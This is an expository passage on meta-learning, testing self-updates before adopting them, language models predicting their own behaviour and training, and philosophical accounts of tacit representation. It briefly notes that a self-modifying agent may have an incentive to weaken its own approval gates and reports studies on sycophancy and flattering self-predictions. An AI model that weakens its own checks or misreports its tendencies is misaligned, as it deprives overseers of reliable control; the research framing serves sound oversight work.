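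## What justifies expecting the next update to be an improvement?

A developer who lets a model keep learning after deployment needs a reason to expect that the next update, on unseen data, will help. Meta-training provides a statistical reason, but it holds only under certain conditions.

### Evidence about an average

If new tasks come from the meta-training distribution, and the model updates as it did in meta-training, its average loss after the update should be low. Collins and colleagues note that MAML should then do at least as well as ordinary training, because it directly optimises what the test measures.

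A low average loss after updating is little evidence about any single update, because the average can be low even if updates did harm on some tasks. It also doesn't show that the update caused the low loss, since a network that was excellent beforehand and slightly worse afterwards still scores well.

Experience with some tasks can tell us about others for the same reason that a poll can tell us about people it didn't reach. A starting point that works for many randomly chosen tasks probably works for more than just those. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, turn this into a bound. With m training tasks and n examples of each, and leaving out constants, it is:

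$$\text{excess loss on a new task} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{mn} + D$$

The excess loss is the loss on the new task after one update, minus the loss that the best possible starting point for that task would have achieved. The first term shrinks as training data grows, and it is the only term if the new task is one of the training tasks. The other term, D, measures how far the new task's data is from the training tasks' data, and more examples of the old tasks do not reduce it.

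The proof requires a small step size and a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, and neural networks' losses don't have that shape. D is also crude because it uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It puts a city where every delivery takes 10.1 minutes as far as possible from one where every delivery takes 10, because no delivery time occurs in both. The bound would then be useless, even though the same starting rate would serve both cities almost equally well.

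### Proving that a change is worth making

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a much stricter standard. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It contains axioms describing its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, which measures expected future reward and accounts for the computing resources used. A proof searcher within the same code generates possible rewrites and attempted proofs. The machine makes a rewrite once it has proved that doing so now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further.

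Further searching could turn up a better rewrite, so the proof implicitly compares the current rewrite with all those alternatives. It also covers the effects on later self-modifications. The guarantee is therefore much stronger than a guarantee that the change helps a little.

However, the machine can't use an improvement it cannot prove, and some true statements have no proof in any given set of axioms. Some improvements are easy to prove, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine when the change takes a moment and the machine has a long life ahead. But to prove that a gradient step on today's text will help with tomorrow's, the axioms would have to include a good deal of information about tomorrow's text. Even then, the proof would concern expected reward, so the outcome could still be bad.

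A Gödel machine uses an explicit self-model to evaluate each change before making it. For a network trained with MAML, the evidence that an update will help comes from the results of similar updates during meta-training.

### The same start with a larger step

The example with a flat and a steep task shows that this justification can easily fail. MAML set the starting parameter to 0.1 for a step size of 0.1. If a developer later doubles the step size to 0.2 without repeating the meta-training, the update on the steep task moves the parameter from 0.1 past the optimum at 1 to 1.72.

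| Step size | Summed loss from the MAML start (0.1) | Summed loss from the ordinary start (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 2.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 5.70 | 0.30 |

At a step size of 0.2, the ordinary start is about eight times better. The MAML start has the advantage only for step sizes between about 0.077 and 0.143, because it was meta-trained for a different step size. Repeating the meta-training with a step size of 0.2 would give a start of 0.9, the same as ordinary training, because the update would then remove 36 per cent of the loss on each task. Training models to resist harmful fine-tuning also simulates particular updates, so its results depend on those updates in the same way.

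With a step size of 0.25, the update from the MAML starting point results in a higher loss than no update. On a quadratic task, a gradient step lowers the loss only if the step size times the curvature is below 2, regardless of the starting point. With the planned step size of 0.1, an update would therefore increase the loss on any new task with a curvature above 20.

Changing the mix of tasks is less dangerous here. At the planned step size, the MAML start stays ahead until more than nine in ten tasks are steep. Extra steps of this size do no harm, and a second one cuts the summed loss from 0.04 to 0.004.

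### When adaptation makes a network worse

Deleu and Bengio (2018), in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, found harmful updates even with the update rule and tasks used in meta-training. They trained two simulated robots, Half-Cheetah and Ant, on tasks that each rewarded running at a particular speed. A single update, based on about 20 trial runs, improved performance at most speeds. But it made Half-Cheetah significantly worse at target speeds between 0.6 and 1.1, and Ant worse between 0.6 and 1.6, even though both ranges were within the training range.

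At those speeds the robots already performed at their best before the update, so it could improve their performance only slightly but could worsen it a lot. Outside the training range, the update still helped about as much as it did inside, although overall performance declined. Deleu and Bengio tried adding a constraint to MAML's objective so that the update would help with high probability on nearly every task, but in early experiments this didn't significantly reduce the problem.

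In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, Atamuradov (2025) meta-trained a simulated robot arm to adapt in one update, then allowed it up to three. When the task was opening a drawer or placing an object on a shelf, the first update helped, but further ones helped little or lowered the return. When the task was closing a door, performance kept improving. In Miranda and colleagues' experiment, discussed earlier, the extra updates made no difference. Noise may explain the contrast, because Miranda and colleagues' network learned simple functions from examples, while the robot arm's gradients were each estimated from a few trial runs.

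Atamuradov's results also show a gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with a final success rate of 21.0% on the training tasks and 13.2% on new ones. Early in meta-training, the success rate was higher on the new tasks, but it levelled off and then fell slightly while the rate on the training tasks kept rising. Among the new tasks, the success rate was 42% for closing a door, which resembles the training task of opening one, and zero for pulling a lever. The only comparison was with an untrained network, so we can't tell whether ordinary training would have done better.

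Other experiments show how much depends on the settings of the inner loop. Antoniou and colleagues note that a single step size for every layer and every step has to be tuned again for each new dataset. Learning the step sizes, one of the changes in MAML++, alone raised accuracy on the task with 20 Omniglot characters from 91.3% to 95.8%, more than any of the other changes did alone. The learned starting point then has to be used with the step sizes learned alongside it.

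*Meta-Dataset* (2019), a benchmark that combines several image collections, at first understated how well first-order MAML performs. After an outsider suggested larger inner-loop step sizes, the researchers found that a value about ten times their original one worked best and significantly improved the scores. They also used the new step size during meta-training, so the result shows how sensitive MAML is to this setting but doesn't test what happens when the step size differs between training and use.

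A mismatch between the simulated and real updates can even help. *Meta-learning with negative learning rates* (2021) treats the step sizes in meta-training and in use as separate choices. For the problems it analyses, the best step size in use is always positive, but the best one in meta-training is negative, so the simulated update goes uphill on the loss. The two-task example suggests how this could happen. Meta-training with exact gradients and a step size of −0.1 gives a start of 0.96, close to the 0.95 that is best when each real update uses only one noisy example. Matching the simulated update to the real one is a sensible default, but it does not guarantee the best result.

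Evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mixed. In tests on synthetic data, *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) found that a single set of learned assumptions, shared by all tasks, did more harm the more new tasks differed from the training tasks. *Meta-learning for cosmological emulation* (2025) found a gentler decline in a MAML-trained network that approximates slow cosmological calculations. A network trained from scratch needed 80 times as many examples to match it on a familiar kind of task, and 40 times as many on a deliberately extreme one.

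*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) is more encouraging still. The researchers meta-trained a six-layer network to judge whether shapes were the same or different, leaving out one kind of task each time. The network generalised reliably to the missing task, even where much larger, conventionally trained networks had failed. Presumably the tasks shared an underlying relation despite their different images, a similarity that Fallah and colleagues' distance measure cannot detect.

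### When the learning method changes too

So far, a person has chosen the update rule. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that may also edit their own update rule, their architecture, the kinds of predictor they can represent, and the procedure for approving edits. Such an agent makes an edit when it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility, as measured on its limited data. Unlike a Gödel machine, it doesn't weigh the edit against better ones it might find later.

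Their main result concerns the reachable family, which is every predictor the agent could end up with by following its policy. When all examples come independently from one fixed distribution, enough data guarantees nearly the best predictor in the family, whatever that distribution is, if and only if the family has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If it is infinite, the family can fit any labels on samples of any size, so a good fit is no evidence of success on new examples.

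Suppose an agent separates two classes of points on a line using a polynomial of degree d. Its predictors can match any labelling of d + 1 points. Raising d never worsens the best fit to the existing data, so an agent whose utility rewards higher degrees could keep raising d, with every edit looking like an improvement, until it can no longer use its data to distinguish a good predictor from one that fits by chance.

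Wang and colleagues propose two gates to prevent this. One keeps every new predictor inside a family of limited capacity that someone fixed before looking at the validation data. The other requires the loss on that data, $\hat R_V$, to fall by a clear margin:

$$\hat R_V(\text{new}) \le \hat R_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

With high probability, every measured loss in the family is within ε of the true loss. Chance could make the new predictor look better by ε and the old one look worse by ε, so the rule subtracts 2ε from the measured improvement. Every accepted edit then lowers the true loss by at least τ. If an agent starts with an error of 30%, the lowest error it can reach is 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, it can make at most ten edits.

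Even with a fixed architecture, an agent can overfit its choice of update rule. Suppose it tries 100 rules that all produce models with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each model on 50 new examples. The highest score will typically be about 93%, by luck alone. An agent that keeps switching to whichever rule scored highest on limited data may do worse in the long run, even if every rule is sound. Wang and colleagues prove that limiting the sum of all step sizes keeps the gap between training loss and true loss small, but their proof does not cover step sizes that an agent chooses by looking at its training examples.

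MAML and TTT-E2E stay within the limit on capacity because gradient updates don't change a network's architecture. For a large language model, though, the limit is so high that ε would be useless with any realistic amount of validation data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often generalise far better than such worst-case theory predicts. Their warning about update rules matters more in practice, because it also applies to a developer who tunes the inner loop on a small validation set.

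### Testing an update before keeping it

An operator who can't prove that an update will help can still test the updated model and keep the update if the validation score rises. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tried this policy in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, on agents that revise their own prompts, tools and memory while the language model's weights stay fixed. On average, 45.59% of the accepted updates were actually worse than what they replaced. Small samples make some bad updates look good, and reusing the same validation data lets later updates overfit to it. A stricter statistical test reduced the share to 2.78%. Both causes of error would also apply to weight updates.

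Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a test of this kind. The operator freezes the updated model and compares it with the old one on fresh examples. $X_i$ is 1 if only the new model gets example i right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The evidence after n examples is:

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i)$$

This works like a gambler's bankroll, which starts at 1. The gambler stakes a fraction λ of it on the new model each time. If the new model is no better, the bankroll does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The operator adopts the update if the bankroll reaches 1/α. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.025, the target is 40, and ten wins in a row are enough to reach it.

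Each test carries some risk of error, so a mistake could become likely over many tests. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total risk, such as 5%, and divide it among the attempts. The first gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and so on. Failed attempts also use up part of the total. Because the shares shrink, later updates need stronger evidence, and the operator will miss some real improvements.

In one simulation, a quick screening on eight examples let at least one useless or harmful change through in 76.5% of runs. The full procedure let none through in 2,000 runs, but used about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that allowed a 5% risk on every test also let none through, with slightly fewer evaluations. In an easier version of the problem, screening alone was enough.

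Wu and colleagues also tested updates to an image classifier's weights. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on development data and 11.9 on a separate set of images, so they adopted it. The second gained 0.4 points on development data but nothing on the separate set, so they kept the existing model. Each confirmation test took about half a minute, while training the candidates took more than an hour per round.

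Before relying on an update to a meta-trained model, an operator would have to check that the optimizer, step size, number of steps and amount of data match those used in meta-training, and that the new data resembles the training tasks. Harmful updates occur even when all these conditions hold, so the operator should also compare the model before and after the update on examples that weren't used to produce it. The operator must keep the old parameters and prevent the updated model from altering the test, since Wang and colleagues point out that an agent free to edit its own gates may have an incentive to weaken them.

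Such a comparison is practical when a new version of a model appears every few hours, but much harder for TTT-E2E, which changes its weights about every 1,000 tokens, separately for each text. For TTT-E2E, the operator can realistically test only the updating procedure as a whole, on a large sample of texts. Wu and colleagues distinguish between approving a particular set of weights and approving a procedure, and approving a procedure does not mean approving every model it produces, since some users' texts could still make the model worse. Both kinds of approval also cover only the score that the operator measured, so an update that improves accuracy could pass even if it weakens the model's safety training.

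## Can a model say how training would change it?

Testing updates takes time and data. If a language model could say beforehand what an update would do to it, an operator could reject some bad updates without running them. To predict an update's effects, the model would have to know how it behaves now and what training on particular data does to a network like itself. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

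### What models know about their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured the behaviour of twelve language models on nine tests, then asked each model to predict its own results. The twelve include three large models counted twice, once with reasoning and once without. One test measures sycophancy. A model answers exam questions in many subjects, and its score in each subject is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so its predictions could not show in which subjects it abandons correct answers most often.

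Even a high correlation would not prove self-knowledge. If every model gives in more often on law than on arithmetic, a model could predict its own pattern well from general knowledge of AI assistants alone. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers and behaviour predicted each model's results.

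| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, from those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from the exact questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
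| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. When a model saw the exact questions, its predictions matched its own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Asking about "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

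On some tests all the models behaved alike, so there was little to know about any one model. On others, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so the poor results there are more informative. Predictions made from the exact questions added a little to what could be inferred from other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.12), but skill at reading the questions might explain this.

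The largest models predicted AI assistants' behaviour better in some respects, but were no better at picking out their own tendencies. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), however, the most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best at a different task, reporting on their own internal states. The findings are compatible, since a model might detect a state present while it answers without knowing how it tends to behave over thousands of answers.

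### Training a model to predict itself

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, including Llama and Gemma, on records of their own behaviour. All four became better at predicting how readily they agree with what they are asked. For Llama, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed how readily they agreed, about five times as much in Llama as in Gemma. A model trained on its old records may therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training.

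Some of the apparent gains did not come from self-knowledge. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-predictions rose by 0.41. But other models' behaviour also predicted Gemma's better, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical, so at most 0.29 of the rise reflects better self-knowledge. The four models showed no consistent gain on tests of capability and sycophancy.

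Another kind of training taught models to predict a feature of their next answer, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the average correlation for its predictions about its general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes information about its next answer when it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report it. They suggest that general behaviour is harder to predict because no single computation contains the rate of a behaviour across many situations. They have not tested this hypothesis by looking inside the models.

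All this concerns present behaviour. Training a model to forecast the effect of an update adds a difficulty, because the training would change the weights the update starts from and so might change the effect.

### Forecasting other networks' training

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how training will go. They collected 682 real language-model training runs, covering pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A forecaster receives the first 20% of a run's loss or reward curve, along with the settings, a description and parts of the training code, and predicts the curve at eight later points.

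The skill score compares the forecast's error with the error from repeating the last visible value. If repeating that value misses by 0.20 on average and the forecast misses by 0.05, the skill on that run is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than repetition scores below 0. To combine runs, the researchers take the geometric mean of the error ratios, so that no single run dominates.

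The table compares one of the strongest of the 11 language models tested with LC-PFN, a network built to extrapolate learning curves. LC-PFN's only input is the curve.

| Type of run | GPT-5.6 Sol | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public, often with sparse records | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Claude Opus 5 did slightly better on three of the four types, with 0.70 on pre-training, 0.43 on reinforcement learning and 0.31 on the public runs. Knowing about the experiment therefore gave little advantage over extrapolating well when the loss curves were smooth. It helped more with the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where Opus scored 0.33 with the curve alone and 0.43 when it also had the settings, description and code.

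The same extra information lowered Opus's skill on fine-tuning runs by 0.19. Opus's average error doubled on the 50 runs from the Open-R1 project and rose by about a fifth on the other 100. GPT-5.6 Sol's skill rose by 0.06, while several other models lost skill, DeepSeek-V3.2 most of all. Giving a model more information about a planned update therefore doesn't always improve its forecast of the result.

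The strongest result came from 72 small runs that Zhao and colleagues trained. In half of them, a code change froze some of the network's parameters after the part of the loss curve that the models could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus both picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run with the lower loss at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116.

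The best models can sometimes anticipate what a change in training will do before the effect is visible. But the runs they forecast belonged to other networks, so this doesn't show that they can forecast their own training. Much of the skill can also come from experience of similar runs. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. And the forecasts are about loss and reward, rather than behavior. A model could predict a loss curve perfectly without knowing whether the training would make it more sycophantic.

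### Writing one's own lessons

A model can also influence its own training without forecasting the result. *Self-Adapting Language Models* introduces SEAL, a system in which the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. SEAL fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on that text and tests the updated model, θ′, on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

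During training, the model writes five self-edits for each passage, and the system tries each one separately. The system then fine-tunes the model to write self-edits more like the one that produced the best answers. As in MAML, the outer loop rewards performance after an update, but here it changes the training data the model writes for itself. The outer loop doesn't differentiate through the update, so each self-edit requires a fine-tuning run and a test, which together take 30 to 45 seconds.

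A 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no update and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Fine-tuning on the passage plus implications the model wrote itself raised this to 39.7% before SEAL training and 47.0% after two rounds of it. Using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. When the model learned 200 passages together, it scored 43.8% with the implications it wrote after SEAL training, 41.0% with those it wrote before, and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's. When it learned passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

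In another experiment, a model with a billion parameters chose how to transform its training examples for small visual puzzles, along with the step size and number of passes. SEAL training raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. A configuration designed by people scored 100%, but the researchers had selected puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the right settings. The experiment used only 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles.

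SEAL shows that a model can learn to choose useful updates for itself without describing what they will do. The model has no access to its own parameters, and the reward depends only on the updated model's answers. It may not have learned much about itself. On single passages, training the model on notes written by GPT-4.1 worked nearly as well as training it on its own, although GPT-4.1 had received no feedback on how the smaller model learns. To separate skill at writing notes from self-knowledge, researchers could train a different model on the same notes. If the notes helped that model just as much, they would not be specific to the model that wrote them.

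### Rewriting another network's weights

*GradReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) gave a language model the access to weights that SEAL lacks, but the weights belonged to another network. Claude Opus 5.5 supervised the training of small image classifiers. Every ten epochs (passes over the training images), it examined recent copies of the weights and the average gradients, then wrote a program that computed new weights from this history without training images. This step could replace an ordinary epoch if the new weights passed a check on 5,000 held-out images.

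Over 12 runs, Opus used 32.8% fewer ordinary epochs than the standard 80 and ended with accuracy 0.31 points lower. But a standard run planned for the same reduced number of epochs did about as well. Opus was 0.18 points ahead, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Opus could read the gradients, but none of its programs used them. Eighty of the 81 programs that proposed new weights averaged recent copies of the weights, a technique published years earlier. In one run, Opus compared several options at the tenth epoch. The current weights scored 84.3% on the held-out images, the average of the last five copies scored 88.7%, and a projection of the weights one epoch ahead scored 48.2%. Opus chose averaging and wrote that it removes noise from training at a high step size. However, it had these test results when it chose, and the study did not ask it to predict them first.

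The choice of update accounted for most of the savings. A fixed rule saved 25.0% of the epochs when it could use averaging and 5.4% when it was restricted to projections. Claude Sonnet 5, in the same role, mostly wrote updates that barely changed the weights. In one run it called its step a "near-no-op" in its notes, which shows that a model can describe an update correctly without producing a useful one.

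### The forecast nobody has tested

| System | What it describes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Models predicting their own test results | Its own present behaviour | Nothing |
| Models forecasting training runs | Other networks' training | Nothing |
| SEAL | Nothing about itself | Itself |
| GradReason | Another network's training history and the planned update | That other network |

Other work comes close to getting a model to describe how an update will change its own behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes introspection adapters, which are add-ons that let a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it has changed. Researchers train one adapter on many fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known change, and then attach it to a new version. Because labelled examples are scarce, *WaXup* (2026) creates extra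 training examples for such systems by averaging the weights of fine-tuned models. These systems describe a change only after it has happened. The models in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) learn to predict changes in their own answers, but those changes come from edits to the prompt, and the models' weights stay the same.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict how training would change a model without asking the model for a prediction. They run the model on the proposed training examples and average its internal activations. They then add a multiple of that average to its activations while it answers a question such as "What is your favourite animal?" If its answers shift towards pandas, they predict that training would have the same effect.

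The training data in these experiments looked harmless, and another language model found no sign of bias in it. The method predicted that the share of answers naming pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and after training it was 30.0%. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, the method predicted a rise from 9.4% to 22.0%, but the share rose to 98.4%. For New York, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the share fell to 3.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multipliers and reported the best result, so these were not blind forecasts. The activations contain some information about the coming change, but the experiments don't show that the model could report it.

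No known study has had a language model predict how a particular update would change its own behaviour and then run the update to check. It is also unknown whether meta-training would improve such predictions. TTT-E2E's training, for example, rewards the model for predicting text well after updates, not for describing the updates.

Meta-training might help a model predict how training would change its answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model so that a gradient step on a passage has roughly the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt. If the match were close enough, the model could predict how it would answer a question after the step by reading the passage and answering the question, even if it knew nothing about its parameters.

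A fair test would start with a meta-trained model and a conventional one that currently behave alike and are equally able to answer questions about themselves. Each would be given the training data and update settings, and would predict how its answers to a fixed set of questions would change. Researchers would then run the updates to check the predictions. They would also use Blandfort and Pawar's controls, asking each model to predict the other's changes and giving an outside model the same information. If the meta-trained model changed more predictably, any model could predict its changes more accurately, so its predictions would be evidence of self-knowledge only if they were better than the outside model's.

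## What would make trained adaptability a tacit representation?

People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and many linguists say that they know those rules tacitly. A network that cannot describe how training would change it might likewise tacitly know something about that change. But philosophers disagree about when a system represents anything. In *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, de Sousa (1991) notes that some AI researchers credit thermostats with simple beliefs, while the philosopher John Searle denies that any computer will really represent anything. Several more careful positions lie in between, and whether a MAML initialization counts as a representation depends on which position you accept.

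### A program that "thinks" it should get its queen out

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because it meant an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing stored in the program amounted to a statement that it should bring its queen out early. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the story and explains how the remark could be true.

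Perhaps the program considers its pieces in order of value, starting with the lowest, and moves the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, the program will reject the other pieces' moves and bring the queen out far too soon, even though the procedure sounds cautious. Or perhaps it contests the centre so badly that good opponents always end up threatening its knights, and only the queen can protect them. In this second case, Cummins argues, it is misleading to say that the program thinks anything about queens, since the opponents contribute as much to the early queen moves as the program does.

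He compares it with directions to his house, such as two lefts, a right, and stop opposite the blue station wagon. The directions contain no address, and you couldn't work out where he lives without following them, either in the street or on a map. But if they took you to the bus depot, you could fairly complain that he had given you the wrong information. MAML's starting value of 0.1 in the example with a flat and a steep task is a little like these directions. A step of the planned size from there leads close to the optimum of whichever task turns up, but you can't tell from the number alone where the step will lead.

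Dennett also distinguished three kinds of representation, which Spitzer (2016) sets out and defends in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. A system explicitly represents something if it physically stores an item with that content, which it can interpret and use. It implicitly represents whatever follows logically from its explicit representations, so a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator, which answers 4 to 2 + 2 without looking up any rule, because engineers arranged its circuits to conform to arithmetic. The circuits enable the calculator to add, but it doesn't consult them as it would a stored rule.

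A MAML start could only be tacit in this sense, because the network stores no explicit statements about updates from which anything could follow.

There is a good argument that some knowledge has to be tacit. If a chess player had to look up a rule before every move, the player would also need a way of applying that rule, and if this required another rule, the process would never end. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applies the argument to neural networks. Its example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a network with a search through possible moves. Suppose AlphaZero prefers one move to another because the positions it found in a search 200 moves deep were better on average. It may not represent this reason explicitly anywhere. The essay warns that researchers who try to make a model safe by listing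 everything it explicitly represents could therefore miss something important.

### One cause behind many performances

Behaviour alone doesn't determine which rule a system follows. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils equally well. W. V. Quine raised this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know a grammar.

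Gareth Evans tied tacit knowledge to the causal structure behind a speaker's abilities. In his example, a language has a hundred sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten descriptions. One speaker has learned all hundred sentences separately, while another has a single state for each name and each description and combines them. Both understand every sentence, but if an injury destroyed the second speaker's state for one name, that speaker would lose all ten sentences containing it. The first speaker could lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine. For Evans, only the second speaker tacitly knows what the name means.

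Martin Davies developed this into a set of conditions that Budding applies to language models. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Inputs that are alike in meaning must share some physical property, so that the system can treat them alike. Most importantly, a single component, which Davies called a causal common factor, must be at work in all the steps from input to output that follow the same pattern. A network that has memorised each case separately lacks a common factor, however good its answers are. An experimenter can test for one by altering part of the network and checking whether all the answers that follow the pattern change, or only one.

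Davies thought that neural networks would fail, because the same word produces a different pattern of activity in each context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that modern language models give words with similar meanings similar patterns, which may be enough for the same mechanism to process them. Her evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model's text mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Such edits mostly held when the prompt was paraphrased and mostly did not affect unrelated facts.

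Budding calls this preliminary. Other researchers found that edits elsewhere in a model worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

### The complaint that the word does no work

William Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists should give up the idea of tacit representation. In *Tacit representation and its problems* (2007), he characterises it as a close link between a system's dispositions and information the system supposedly holds inexplicitly. But a disposition alone isn't enough for representation, since sugar is disposed to dissolve in water without representing how to do so.

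Ramsey tests theories with what he calls the job description challenge. As Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez explain in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (2009), a theorist has to show that a structure serves as a representation inside the system. Ramsey argues that nobody has shown this for tacit representations. He similarly objects that an inner detector with "the function of causing something to happen in certain conditions" might be only a relay switch, so having that function is no reason to call it a representation.

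*Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of the same book, compares representation with the solid spheres that once held up the stars. Ptolemy's astronomy needed the spheres to keep the moving stars from drifting apart. Copernicus kept them even though the stars stood still in his system and no longer needed holding in place. Ramsey suspects that theorists of neural networks have kept representations for similar reasons. He asks the reader to imagine a purely mechanical account of some mental ability, one without representations. This is almost impossible by current standards, because any inner state that responds to an input counts as representing it, and any architecture that produces the ability counts as encoding know-how. We therefore learn almost nothing from being told that a system represents something.

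MAML's simulated updates have a better claim to be representations by Ramsey's standard. He accepts structural representations, which, like maps and simulations, work by standing in for what they model. A simulated update stands in for a later, real one in much this way, and the outer loop relies on the resemblance between them. But the simulation is part of the training process, and developers discard it along with the adapted parameters. The initialization they keep was shaped by the simulation but does not itself stand in for an update.

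### What a state is for

Function-based accounts try to explain what makes an effect a representation. On Fred Dretske's version, which Spitzer adopts, a state carries information about something if that thing reliably causes it. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it. A representation must also have the function of carrying that information, a function it can acquire through natural selection, learning or design. A fuel gauge that sticks at full misrepresents the tank because its function is to show the fuel level.

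Ruth Millikan's version puts more weight on whatever uses the state. Roughly, a state represents the condition that must hold for its user to do its job in the way that explains why that user was selected. For example, a signal in a frog's brain makes its tongue shoot out. This has fed frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the signal represents food, and it is wrong when the frog snaps at an inedible pellet.

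These positions give four tests for whether trained adaptability is a tacit representation. Evans and Davies ask whether one state underlies many adaptations. The function-based accounts require that the state can be wrong and that something in the system uses it. Ramsey asks whether calling the state a representation explains more than describing the mechanism does.

An ordinary pretrained network serves as a control. Developers update such networks too, so a test that the control passes doesn't detect anything that meta-training added. The earlier example of a key and its lock also belongs in the comparison.

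| | MAML start | Learned optimizer | Pretrained network, as to its own updates | Metal key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state behind many adaptations | Yes in a toy model, plausible in larger ones | Yes on simple problems | Yes | Yes, if it is a master key |
| Can be wrong | Disputed | Yes | No | It can fail to fit |
| Something uses it | Only weakly | Yes | Only weakly | No |
| The label explains more | Very little | Somewhat | No | No |

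### Does one state underlie many adaptations?

Davies's condition requires a component that makes a difference to all of a network's adaptations and that an experimenter could change without disturbing everything else. Every adaptation of a MAML network starts from the same parameters, but that can't be enough for tacit representation, because it is equally true of a network with random parameters.

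Arnold and colleagues' toy model, $\hat{y} = abx$, has one. With a step size of 0.25, MAML starts a at 0 and b at 2, so that a single update makes ab equal to the slope of any new line. Suppose an experimenter halves b before the update:

| Slope of the new line | ab before the update | ab after, with b = 2 | ab after, with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |

Every adaptation now goes only a quarter of the way, whatever the slope. The predictions before the update don't change, because a is still 0. So b is a common cause of all the adaptations, and it affects nothing until an update happens.

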